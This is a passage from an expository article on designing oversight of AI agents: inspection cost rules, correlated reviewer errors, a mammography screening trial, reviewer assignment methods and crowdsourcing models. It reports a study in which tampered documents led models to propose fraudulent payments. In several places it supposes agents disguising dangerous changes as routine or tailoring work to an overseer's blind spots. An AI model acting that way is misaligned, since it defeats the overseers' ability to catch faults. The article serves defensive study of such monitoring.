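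In traditional payment control, the same person reads all three documents. An AI model may be less suited to this, since misleading text in one document can affect how it handles the others. Pandey and colleagues tested five models on payments supported by five documents, one of which an attacker had sometimes altered. When the models read all five documents together, four of them proposed the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks, and the fifth, Claude Opus 4.8, never did. The researchers then had each model read the documents in separate calls, and a fixed program compared the answers, accepting a value only if at least four documents supported it. This produced no fraudulent payments, and the program declined to pay in at most 6% of cases.

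The same model read all five documents, so the protection came from separating the evidence. That protection would fail if the model misread several documents in the same way, but in 654 readings of unaltered documents for each set-up, no two agreed on a wrong value.

The drawback of separate reading is that overseers who each read one source can't notice contradictions between sources, so something else has to compare their findings. GPT-5.5 accepted the false details every time it read the altered document alone. When it read all five documents, it proposed the fraudulent payment in only 72% of attacks, presumably because it sometimes noticed that the altered document contradicted the others.

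### Essays, proofs and research results

Zanolini's results concern payments, and should extend most readily to other actions that overseers can check against independent records, such as refunds, changes of address and requests for access to a building. Even then, the records may all match when the action should not happen. If an employee orders a laptop for a relative, for example, the order, delivery report and invoice will match. Separating duties helps here, because someone other than the employee has to approve the order.

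For a change to a computer program, Zanolini suggests using the specification and the tests as sources. These are separate sources only if different people wrote them. An agent that misunderstood how a shop should calculate tax may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and its program will then pass them.

An essay's factual claims can have separate sources too. One overseer might check a figure against the study the essay cites, while another looks for it in official statistics. Two newspaper articles based on the same press release would count as one source. But no outside record can settle whether the essay's argument is convincing, so overseers have to read the same text to judge that, and they may reasonably disagree. The two-source rule assumes that every question has one right answer, and Zanolini did not test it on questions of judgement.

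Most of the evidence for a mathematical proof is in the proof itself. If one overseer can show that a step doesn't follow, the proof fails however many others approved it. When the proof is in a formal language, a fixed program can check every step, but it cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. An overseer needs to compare the two, and should probably do so before reading the agent's explanation of why they match.

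Independent evidence is harder to get for research results. Suppose an AI agent reports that a new training method makes models more honest. If the agent wrote the paper, the code and the experiment log, all three count as one source. Rerunning the code creates a record that the agent did not write, but any flaw in the honesty test will affect the new run too. A test designed by another team would be a better second source, unless both teams measure honesty in the same mistaken way.

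## Which items should be checked more than once?

In the twelve-item example, every item was equally likely to be faulty and every fault did the same harm, so checking each item once caught the most faults. Real items differ in both respects. A mistake in the shop's product descriptions might lead to a few refunds, while a mistake in its payment code could expose thousands of customers' card numbers. If the difference in harm is large enough, a second check of the payment code does more good than a first check of a description.

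### The rule for adding a check

Inspection theory, which grew out of factory quality control, compares what a check costs with the losses it prevents. An organisation should add a check to an item if:

fault probability × loss × reduction in misses > cost of the check + cost of its false alarms

The fault probability is the chance that the item is faulty before anyone checks it, and the loss is the harm the fault does if it gets through. Their product is the item's expected loss. The reduction in misses is how much the extra check lowers the chance that every overseer misses the fault, assuming that any one flag stops the item.

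If each overseer misses a fraction p of faults, a first check removes 1 − p of the expected loss. The joint-miss formula given earlier implies that a second check removes a further p(1 − p)(1 − r) of the original expected loss, where r is the error correlation. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.4, the first check removes 80% of the expected loss and the second removes 9.6%. The second check removes much less because only a fifth of the loss remains and the second overseer catches only 48% of the faults that the first one missed.

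Suppose there is time for one more check, which could be a second check of one item or a first check of another. If both cost the same, the second check is the better choice only if its item has more than 0.8/0.096 = 8.3 times the expected loss of the unchecked one. If the overseers' errors were independent, it would need more than 5 times. In general, the threshold is 1/(p(1 − r)):

| Miss rate | r = 0 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
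|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 33 | 100 |
| 20% | 5 | 8.3 | 25 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |

Second checks are therefore most useful when overseers are weak. The code reviewers in Song's experiment missed about 60% of the planted errors, and their misses had a correlation of 0.31, so the threshold is only 2.4.

The next table applies the rule to four changes to the online shop, using a miss rate of 20%.

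| Change | Chance of a fault | Loss if released | Expected loss | First check removes | Second removes, r = 0.4 | Second removes, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment code | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $800 | $96 | $160 |
| Tax calculation | 3% | $10,000 | $300 | $240 | $29 | $48 |
| Confirmation email | 5% | $1,000 | $50 | $40 | $5 | $8 |
| Product description | 10% | $100 | $10 | $8 | $1 | $2 |

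A manager who has time for four checks and assumes their errors are independent would check the payment code and the tax calculation twice each. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.4, a second check of the tax calculation is worth less than a first check of the email, so the fourth check should go to the email. The product description is the change most likely to be faulty, but it gets no check in either case because a fault there would do so little harm.

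If the budget isn't fixed, costs determine when to stop adding checks. Suppose a check costs $2 and a false alarm takes $20 of staff time to investigate. Each overseer flags 5% of sound items. If their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.4, adding a second overseer raises the share of sound items flagged by 2.9 percentage points. The second check then costs about $2.50, including false alarms, so it is worthwhile for every change except the product description. If each false alarm delayed a release and cost $200, the second check of the email would cost about $7 and no longer be worthwhile.

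The value of a third check depends on why the overseers' errors are correlated. The third check removes only 0.019 of the expected loss in the earlier model where the overseers repeat one another's verdicts on 40% of items, but 0.050 in the model where some faults are subtle.

### Repeat inspection in factories

Raz and Bricker (1993) studied how to choose a sequence of unreliable inspections that minimizes the total cost of inspections and penalties for mistakes. Finding the best sequence can require a long search. *Economic optimization in a fixed sequence of unreliable inspections* deals with the simpler problem of choosing which inspections to keep when their order is fixed. It reports that "greedy" methods, which make the best available choice at each step, gave very good results across 1,440 test problems. This gives some support to adding checks one at a time, as in the shop example.

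*An optimal repeat inspection plan with several classifications* (Duffuaa and Khan, 2002) applies the same approach to components whose failure would be disastrous, such as aircraft parts. Inspectors check one feature of a component at a time, and after each check they pass the component, send it for repair or scrap it. Components that pass every check may go through the whole cycle again. To choose the number of cycles, the planner calculates the total cost per accepted component with no inspection, then with one cycle, then with two, and stops when another cycle would no longer reduce the cost.

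A follow-up, *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures of a general repeat inspection plan* (Duffuaa and Khan, 2005), varied the inspectors' error rates. Accepting a faulty component cost 100,000 units, scrapping a good one cost 10,000, and inspecting one feature cost 100. The table gives the best number of cycles when the other kinds of error, such as confusing repairable components with scrap, stayed at 1%.

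| Good features wrongly scrapped | 1% of scrap missed | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A second inspection cycle became worthwhile as inspectors missed more faults, but never when they wrongly scrapped 10% or more of the good features. Even though accepting a bad component cost ten times as much as scrapping a good one, the cost of repeated false alarms offset the savings.

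As a result, less accurate inspectors can produce a cleaner output, as the row for 5% false alarms shows. When inspectors miss 5% of scrap, one cycle is best, and 2.2% of accepted components are faulty. When they miss 10%, the extra mistakes justify a second cycle, which leaves only 0.4% faulty. But the total cost rises by 18%, and the cost of wrongly scrapped components more than doubles.

These formulas assume that inspectors' misses are independent from one cycle to the next. If each cycle misses 10% of faults, two independent cycles would miss 1%, but two cycles whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 would miss 4.6%. A factory that has the same inspector recheck components with the same gauge, or an organisation that asks the same AI model twice, may therefore gain much less than the table suggests.

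Duffuaa and Khan also give a rule for ordering inspections within a cycle by their ratio of cost to rejection rate, lowest first. A rejected component needs no further inspection, so cheap inspections that reject many components should come first. For overseers, suppose automated tests cost 10 cents and stop 5% of changes, an AI judge costs $2 and stops 10%, and a human reviewer costs $50 and stops 12%. The ratios are 2, 20 and about 417, so the tests should run first and the human should review only the changes that pass both the tests and the AI judge. This assumes that one flag is enough to stop a change.

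### More items or more ratings per item?

Researchers who evaluate AI models face a similar choice when they pay people to rate the models' outputs. With money for 1,000 ratings, they could collect one rating on each of 1,000 outputs or ten on each of 100.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Three professional translators had marked the errors in each translation of 181 documents, produced by 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller sets of these ratings to simulate studies that rank the systems, and measured how often a repeat study would preserve every clear difference between systems that the original had found. For the same number of ratings, rating each translation once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents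 twice.

For a fixed number of ratings, researchers can estimate a system's average quality most precisely by rating each item once. If they rate N items K times each, the variance of their estimate is a/N + b/(NK), where a is the variance in quality between items and b is the variance between ratings of the same item. For a fixed total of M = NK ratings, this equals (aK + b)/M, which is smallest when K = 1. Rating more items reduces both terms of the variance, while rating the same items again reduces only the second. If a and b are equal, rating 50 items twice gives a variance 50% higher than rating 100 items once.

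The calculation treats every rating as independent, although some translators rate more harshly than others. Riley and colleagues found that rankings became much more stable when the same person rated all the systems' translations of a document, so that a harsh rater affected every system equally. They warn that their advice, which is for trained professionals ranking systems, may not apply to less expert raters or other tasks.

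A different measure can reverse the answer. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used simulations based on people's ratings of offensive comments to study how many ratings a researcher would need to distinguish a nearly perfect model from a slightly worse one.

One measure calculated how far each of two models was from the average human rating of each comment. For this measure, collecting more ratings per comment was better, sometimes as many as 100, because an average of only a few ratings is unreliable and affects the size of both models' errors. Another measure counted how often one model came closer than the other. If the models' errors are 0.10 and 0.12, changing the first to 0.11 doesn't change which model is closer, so researchers did better to spend the money on more comments.

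Homan and colleagues treated each rating as if it came from a new person, but one person usually rates many items and has the same habits throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked individual raters in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In their largest dataset, people had rated 107,620 social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. When their simulation accounted for who had rated each batch, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Twenty ratings from one lenient person provide less information than twenty from different people, for the same reason that correlated overseers provide less than independent ones.

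The best number of ratings per item still depended on the dataset and the measure. When individual raters were tracked, comparing models' accuracy on the toxicity data required only one rating per comment, but comparing their average errors required 20. For 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, the best numbers were 40 for accuracy and 100 for average error. Pandita and colleagues tried no more than 100, so the best number for average error may be higher.

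These studies are useful for deciding how to measure an AI system, but they don't settle how to catch its faults. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. An overseer checks a random 1,000, which contain about ten faults, and staff confirm eight of the faults it flags. A manager who knows that the overseer misses 20% of faults can correct for this and estimate that there are about 100 overall. That rough estimate is reasonable, but 92 faulty changes still go out.

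When overseers estimate an average, their errors can cancel or be corrected afterwards, but a fault they miss does its damage however well they did on the other items. To catch faults, they should therefore concentrate on the items with the highest expected loss. Those items are unusual, so their fault rate is a poor guide to the rate among the rest. An organisation that needs both to catch faults and to estimate the overall fault rate should keep a small random sample for measurement and choose its other checks by risk.

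### Adding checks where the risk is highest

Suppose a first overseer checks 1,000 changes, 20 of them faulty. It flags 16 faulty changes and 49 sound ones, so 935 pass, including four faulty ones. Rechecking all 935 would catch about two more faults. If a risk score placed 16 of the 20 faults among the riskiest 100 changes, about 83 of those 100 would pass the first check, and rechecking only these would catch 1.5 faults on average. The organisation would get about four-fifths of the benefit of a full recheck for less than a tenth of the work.

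A large medical trial tested a version of this idea. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray that can reveal breast cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Standard double reading found about 5 per 1,000 in the trial, so the second reader probably increases the number of cancers found by about a tenth. This doubles the number of readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

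In the Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Earlier studies suggested that the score would be a good guide, because 87–90% of the cancers found by screening were in mammograms that scored 10. Those mammograms were therefore at least 60 times as likely as the others to contain such a cancer.

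The main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the results for the 105,934 women in the trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload.

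| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the trial met its safety standard by ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show that AI reduced them. The ASCO Post's headline, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, therefore overstates the interval cancer result.

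Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers were clinically important, because many were small invasive tumours and the least aggressive kind of early, non-invasive cancer did not increase.

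The trial doesn't isolate the effect of overlap because the AI did more than decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. On mammograms with risk scores of 8 to 10, it also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at after reading the image unaided. Radiologists could also see the risk scores and were told to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any of this could have helped them find more cancers. A trial could separate the effects by adding a group in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the same scores and marks.

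Every mammogram that the AI processed was also read by at least one radiologist. The results therefore support replacing many second human readings with an AI reading, but they don't show that a single check is enough. In both groups, the second radiologist in a double reading could see the first one's verdict, so the two readings were less independent than they could have been.

### Where the risk estimate can go wrong

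A risk score that is good at finding typical faults may be worse at finding the ones that overseers miss. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 45% of interval cancers were in mammograms with a score of 10, compared with nearly 90% of the cancers found at screening. So under the trial's rule, more than half of the cancers that two radiologists had missed would have had only one reader.

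AI oversight has the same problem, particularly if one model both scores the risk and checks the item. A model that doesn't recognise a security flaw will probably give the change a low score and then pass it. An agent trying to avoid scrutiny could also make a dangerous change look routine. Scores based on facts that the agent can't easily disguise are safer. For example, a fixed program can require two checks for any change to the payment system, however harmless the agent's description sounds.

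An agent's past performance can also mislead, because good review hides its mistakes from whoever decides how much review it needs. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) describes this problem, called masking. In one example, an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who looked only at the finished work would put the agent's error rate at 10% instead of 33%, and might remove the checks that were keeping the work accurate. The fault probability in the marginal-check rule therefore has to come from the agent's work before anyone corrects it.

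Azevedo also calculates how much of an agent's work needs a first check. If the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of its errors and the organisation wants 80% of the finished work to be right, the reviewer has to check at least 85% of the agent's work. An organisation that can't do that many checks would miss its target even if it never checked anything twice. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can't tell in advance which work is likely to be wrong, so a good risk score would lower the figure.

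### Two reviews first, then more

An organisation can also use early verdicts to decide which items need more checks. AAAI, a large AI conference, did this in 2021, according to *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022). The conference had previously given each paper three reviews. In 2021, each paper started with two, and the organisers rejected it if both reviewers recommended rejection with high confidence. They gave the remaining papers two more reviews.

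This first phase eliminated 2,615 of 7,133 papers, or 37%, and each of those papers used one fewer review than under the old system. The organisers could then assign the saved reviews to papers that might still be accepted.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimated that a paper rejected early would have had a 2.9% chance of acceptance with full review. They used papers that had a missing or unconfident review in the first phase, which went on to the second phase whatever their scores and eventually received more reviews. They drew pairs of reviews from these papers, checked which pairs would have led to early rejection, and compared the results with the final decisions.

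That amounts to about 76 papers. Giving all 2,615 rejected papers two more reviews would have taken 5,230 reviews, or about 69 for each decision changed. Most organisers would probably find that too much work.

The estimate has some weaknesses. Papers that fail to get two confident reviews may be unusual, for instance because few reviewers know the subject. The final decision also took account of the reviews in the sampled pair, which makes the pair look more reliable than it would if compared with a separate panel. The 2.9% measures disagreement with the conference's final decisions, which may be wrong. If most reviewers undervalue a certain kind of work, extra reviews will seldom get it accepted, and its rejection won't count as a mistake in the estimate.

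The conference's approach drew on a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which two independent committees reviewed the same papers. According to Leyton-Brown and colleagues, the committees reliably identified the best and worst papers but often disagreed about whether to accept borderline ones. Extra reviews are most likely to change the decision on these borderline papers.

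However, the most uncertain verdicts are not always the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. A conference loses little by accepting one borderline paper instead of another of similar quality. In the shop, reviewers might argue over the wording of an email but all confidently pass a fault in the payment code. Under the marginal-check rule, the next check would go to the payment code unless the chance of a fault there was very small.

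### The trouble with waiting for disagreement

A common way to reduce review work is to have two overseers check each item and add a third only when they disagree. This works well for false alarms, but it can't find faults that both overseers miss. The table shows what happens to faulty items when each overseer misses 20% of faults.

| Verdicts on a faulty item | Independent errors | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
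| Both flag it | 64% | 70.4% |
| They disagree | 32% | 19.2% |
| Both pass it | 4% | 10.4% |

The third overseer sees only the items on which the first two disagree, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch faults that both passed. Even if it settled every dispute correctly, 10.4% of faults would still get through at a correlation of 0.4, the same share that two overseers alone would miss under an "any flag" rule.

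Correlation also makes the system look better than it is. As correlation rises from 0 to 0.4, disputes over faulty items fall by 40%, while more than twice as many faults escape. A manager who took fewer disputes as a sign of better work would cut back on review just as the overseers became less able to catch each other's mistakes. Even when Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous, about one in eleven of their answers was wrong.

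AAAI's rule avoided part of this problem by ending a paper's review after two confident rejections but giving it two more reviews after two recommendations to accept. In AI oversight, passing a dangerous item is usually the worse mistake, so the equivalent rule would stop an item after two flags without further review, but send a high-risk item to a third overseer even if two had passed it.

Whether to recheck flagged items or passed ones depends on which error matters more. In the example of 1,000 changes, the first overseer flagged 65, of which 49 were sound. If a second overseer rechecked those 65 and the organisation stopped only the changes that both flagged, false alarms would fall from 49 to 21 at a correlation of 0.4. This would take only 65 more checks and save staff a lot of time, but the system would be less safe because the number of faults caught would fall from 16 to 14.

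Rechecking passed items catches more faults but takes far more checks, so it makes sense to recheck the items with the highest expected loss. The third overseer of a high-risk item should also read different evidence from the first two where possible. Rechecking a random sample of the items that everyone passed can help measure how many faults were missed, though it will catch few of them when faults are rare.

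## Which overseers should be assigned to which items?

After an organisation decides how many checks each item should get, it has to choose which overseers make them. Large AI conferences solve this problem for thousands of papers and reviewers at a time, and their methods apply to AI overseers with some changes.

### The basic assignment problem

Conference organisers first give every pairing of a reviewer and a paper a suitability score. The score usually depends on how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own publications, whether their subject areas match, and whether the reviewer asked for the paper (a request called a bid). The organisers also set the number of reviewers each paper needs and the most papers any reviewer can take. As Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, the standard method then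 looks for the assignment with the largest total score:

maximise the sum of score(r, p) × x(r, p)

Here x(r, p) is 1 if reviewer r gets paper p and 0 otherwise. Every paper must have exactly the required number of reviewers, and no reviewer may exceed the limit.

Suppose three papers need one reviewer each, and Ana, Ben and Cleo can each take one. This case is small enough to solve by hand.

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
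|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Ben** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Cleo** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

It is tempting to start with the best match, which is Ana and paper 1. Cleo then gets paper 2 and Ben gets paper 3, for a total of 1.5. But there are only six possible assignments, and listing them all shows that this one isn't the best:

| Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Total score | Lowest score |
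|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ana | Cleo | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Ben | Cleo | Ana | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Ana | Cleo | Ben | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Cleo | Ana | Ben | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Ana | Ben | Cleo | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Cleo | Ben | Ana | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Ana should review paper 2, even though paper 1 is her best match, because Ben is nearly as good as she is on paper 1 and much worse on paper 2. A real conference has far too many possible assignments to list, but finding the best one is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even at that size.

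### The worst-served paper

The assignment with the largest total gives paper 3 to Cleo, who is hardly suited to it. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2018) argue in *PeerReview4All* that the standard method tends to give unusual papers, especially interdisciplinary ones, poorly suited reviewers, because few reviewers are well suited to them and those few add more to the total when assigned to other papers.

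Their method adds up the scores of each paper's reviewers and looks for the assignment that makes the smallest of these sums as large as possible. It then fixes the reviewers of the paper with the smallest sum and repeats this for the remaining papers. Finding the exact optimum is too slow for a large conference, so the method approximates it, with a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the conference grows. In the example, the best assignment gives paper 3 to Ana, paper 1 to Ben and paper 2 to Cleo. The lowest score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, while the total falls only from 1.7 to 1.6.

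A code change in a rare programming language might be the AI oversight equivalent of an interdisciplinary paper. The standard method could assign it to the weakest overseers, even if a fault there would do a lot of harm. Multiplying each item's scores by its expected loss would make this less likely. Protecting the worst-served item is more useful when nobody knows the expected losses, or when an attacker can choose where to put a fault.

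### Random assignment

A reviewer who knows how the program works can manipulate it. Some reviewers have agreed to bid for one another's papers and praise them. Others have sought out papers they dislike in order to reject them, which Jecmen and colleagues call torpedo reviewing.

To make this harder, Jecmen and colleagues limit the probability of any single pairing. The program finds the probabilities that maximize the expected total within that limit, then randomly draws an assignment according to them. With a 50% limit in the example, the best plan is to toss a coin between the assignments that score 1.7 and 1.5. They share no pairings, so nobody has more than a 50% chance of getting a particular paper. The average total is 1.6, or 94% of the maximum. On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, another AI conference, a 50% limit kept 90.8% of the maximum.

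The same limit protects AI oversight against an agent that has learned one overseer's blind spots. If the agent can predict which overseer will read its work, it can tailor the work to that overseer. With a 50% limit, an agent that can fool only one overseer would fail at least half the time.

A simple limit on each pairing's probability may leave the assignment more predictable than necessary. If three reviewers are equally suited to a paper, a 50% limit allows the program to choose between two of them and exclude the third, although giving each a one-third chance would produce an equally good match. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by giving less credit for each further increase in a pairing's probability, so the program tends to spread the chances out.

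Conference organisers have disagreed about how much random assignment worsens matches. Leyton-Brown and colleagues, who ran AAAI's 2021 conference, thought it could make them significantly worse, and discarded suspicious bids instead. AAAI's organisers used random assignment the following year, which made it possible to measure the effect on match quality.

### Comparing assignments afterwards

Random assignment lets an organisation estimate how a different assignment would have performed. Suppose the online shop sends each change to its payment code to overseer A with probability 0.8 and to overseer B with probability 0.2. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, A checks 800 and catches 600, while B checks 200 and catches 180. Together they catch 78%. To estimate the share they would have caught with the probabilities reversed, the manager weights each check by its new probability divided by its old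 one. A's checks get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and B's get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate is (600 × 0.25 + 180 × 4)/1,000, or 87%.

This works because the changes were assigned to overseers at random. If a manager had sent B the changes that looked easy, B's catch rate might be higher only because its changes were easier to check. The method also requires that every pairing in the new plan had some chance of occurring under the old one. If B had never checked payment code, we could not tell from the records how well B would do there.

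Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, applied this method to a workshop with 95 papers and to AAAI 2022, where 8,450 papers each had one senior reviewer randomly assigned from a pool of 3,145. When an alternative plan included pairings that could not have occurred, they calculated a range for the plan by assuming the worst and then the best plausible result for those pairings. They found that assignments should rely more on the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's writing, and that randomness reduced review quality only slightly.

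They measured quality by how expert and how confident reviewers said they were. That is a weak measure for people and probably a worse one for AI models, which can be confidently wrong. An organisation that plants known faults among its items can instead measure the share of those faults that reviewers catch.

### Keeping close colleagues apart

The methods so far score each reviewer separately, so they could give a paper two reviewers who think alike. At AAAI 2021, the assignment program subtracted 0.3 from the total score when it gave a paper two reviewers who had ever published together, and 0.2 when they only had a co-author in common. A perfect match between one reviewer and one paper was worth 1. The program would therefore separate two co-authors if doing so lowered total suitability by less than 0.3. The organisers wanted a wider range of views on each paper and fewer opportunities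 for reviewers to collude.

In a simulation with that year's papers, Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that this program assigned 118 pairs of co-authors to review the same paper, compared with 509 for the previous year's method. The penalty reduced average suitability by only 1.17%, because the typical paper had more than 1,400 sufficiently qualified reviewers and the program could nearly always find a good substitute.

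Considering every pair made the problem too large to store in memory. The program therefore started without the penalties, added them for co-authors it had assigned to the same paper, and solved the problem again. Ten rounds took 52 hours, while the older method took less than one. Assigning two reviewers to each paper and then adding two more was about five times faster than assigning all four at once, and lowered the total by only 0.02%. So an organisation that waits for early verdicts before ordering more checks, as AAAI did, should lose little by not planning every pairing in advance.

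Jecmen and colleagues also studied strict limits on which pairs of reviewers may share a paper. With arbitrary limits, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But if the reviewers fall into separate groups, such as universities, and no two from the same group may review the same paper, their program finds the best assignment efficiently. AI models also fall into groups, by developer or by the model they derive from. However, an organisation may have only three or four suitable model families, so requiring each overseer of an item to come from a different family could mean using a much weaker one.

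### When nobody knows who is reliable

A suitability score requires some knowledge of how good each overseer is, which usually comes from testing the overseers on items with known answers. When such items are scarce, the Dawid-Skene method can estimate reliability from the overseers' verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene developed the method in 1979 to combine several clinicians' classifications of the same patients.

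Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018), in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing*, describe it as two steps that a computer repeats until the results settle:

1. Using the current estimate of each overseer's reliability, calculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate again how often each overseer is right.

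Majority verdicts can provide the starting point. The full method gives each overseer a table with the probability of each verdict for each true answer. For yes-or-no verdicts, the table reduces to a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. A simpler version uses a single accuracy for each overseer.

As an example of the simpler version, suppose A, B and C check the same 100 items, half of them faulty. They all agree on 51 items. A is the odd one out on 11, B on 15 and C on 23. Measured against the majority, A is right 89% of the time, B 85% and C 77%. These figures overstate the accuracy of B and C because each overseer's own vote helps to decide the majority. Repeating the two steps moves the estimates towards 90%, 80% and 70%, the only accuracies above 50% that would produce exactly this pattern if the overseers were independent. The method also changes how much a lone objection counts. When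 A disagrees with both others, A has a 49% chance of being right, so a cautious organisation would not let them overrule A.

The method assumes that errors are independent given the true answer, and it can fail badly when they aren't. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are right 70% of the time and always give the same verdict. A then agrees with them on 66% of items. Under the independence assumption, the best fit is that B and C are never wrong and A is right 66% of the time, so the method ranks the best overseer last. Real AI judges' errors overlap less than this, but they do overlap, which may be why the method did worse than a plain majority vote on Kohli's main dataset.

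A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty for each item. As difficulty rises, every worker's accuracy approaches chance, but a worker who is better than chance on easy items is never worse than chance on hard ones. GLAD therefore can't represent the faults that matter most here, those that mislead most of the overseers at once.

The Dawid-Skene method also needs plenty of verdicts. For an overseer who gives scores from 1 to 10, it has to estimate 100 probabilities, and a few dozen verdicts are too few to do this reliably. Jin and colleagues describe two remedies: pooling the results of similar workers and mixing in some questions with known answers. Known answers can also expose mistakes that the overseers share.

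### How many checks does each item need?

The Dawid-Skene method takes the assignment as given. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2013) also works out how to assign the items. The workers it studies answer yes-or-no questions online for a few cents each, and some of them guess.

The assignment is random but regular, meaning that every item gets the same number of workers and every worker gets the same number of items. Randomness helps because each worker's answers can be compared with those of many others. If the same three people were always assigned together, we couldn't tell from their answers how they compare with anyone else.

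A program then estimates the answers and the workers' reliability together. It adds up the answers to each item, giving more weight to workers who seem reliable, and raises a worker's weight when their answers match the weighted results on other items. When it checks a worker's answer to an item, it leaves that answer out of the result, so that workers don't get credit for agreeing with themselves.

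The number of checks needed per item depends on the quality of the whole group:

q = the average of (2 × accuracy − 1)²

This is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone is always right. To reach a given error rate, the number of checks per item must grow in proportion to:

(1/q) × log(1/error rate)

If all the overseers are 90% accurate, q is 0.8² = 0.64, compared with 0.4² = 0.16 if they are all 70% accurate, so by this rule the less accurate group needs four times as many checks. The square appears for the same reason that a pollster needs four times as many interviews to detect a lead half the size.

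The formula describes how the number of checks grows, not the exact number needed. For a simple majority vote among equally good overseers, a direct calculation shows an even larger gap. Bringing the error rate below 1% takes five independent overseers if each is 90% accurate, but 31 if each is 70% accurate. But because the number of checks grows only logarithmically as the target error rate falls, cutting the target from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the checks.

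In a mixed group, majority voting can be much less efficient. If 16% of workers are always right and the rest guess, q is again 0.16, but a majority vote gives each guesser as much weight as each expert. In the worst case, the number of checks it needs grows with 1/q² instead of 1/q, a factor of about 39 instead of about 6.

The weighted method beats a majority vote only if there are enough answers to estimate which workers are reliable. According to Karger and colleagues, this requires (checks per item − 1) × (items per worker − 1) × q² to exceed 1. With three checks per item and a q of 0.16, each worker has to check at least 21 items. In a small test with 28 online workers comparing colours, the weighted method began to do better than the majority vote at about eight checks per item.

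Three of Karger and colleagues' assumptions fit AI overseers poorly. The first, which Dawid and Skene also make, is that errors are independent given the truth. When errors are correlated, extra checks stop helping much sooner than the formula predicts. The second is that all items are equally difficult. The third is that an employer can't identify good workers and hire them again. Because of the third assumption, Karger and colleagues found that adjusting the assignment as answers came in helped little in most cases, and they concluded that a good rating system for workers could change this. A company can call the same AI model as often as it likes, so it can test its overseers first and then give the best ones more work.

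### A penalty for correlated errors

AAAI's program needs only a small change to suit AI overseers. Instead of subtracting points when two reviewers have published together, it can subtract them when two overseers tend to make the same mistakes:

total suitability − w × (sum of the error correlations of every two overseers who share an item)

The weight w determines how much the program will give up in suitability to separate similar overseers.

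Suppose the shop changes its payment code and its refund code. Each change needs two overseers, and A, B, C and D can each check one change. The table gives the share of faults each overseer would catch alone.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
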